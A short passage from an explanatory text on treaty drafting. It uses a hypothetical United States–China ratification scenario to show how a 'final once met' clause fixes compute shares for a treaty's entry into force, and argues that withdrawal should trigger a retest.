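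A clause that makes the threshold **final once met** can undo the effect of recalculating shares. Suppose that the treaty also requires twenty ratifications. The United States and China ratify on the day of signature, with 82 per cent of compute between them, and the twentieth state, with almost no compute, joins two years later, when the ratifiers' share has fallen to 71 per cent. Without the clause, the treaty would need more members, but with it the treaty enters into force because the ratifiers met the threshold two years earlier. The clause in effect fixes the shares on the day the ratifiers first reach the threshold.

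The clause should cover changes in the data but not a ratifier's withdrawal. If China withdrew its instrument before the twentieth state joined, the other ratifiers would never have reached 80 per cent by themselves, so the depositary should test the condition again without China.
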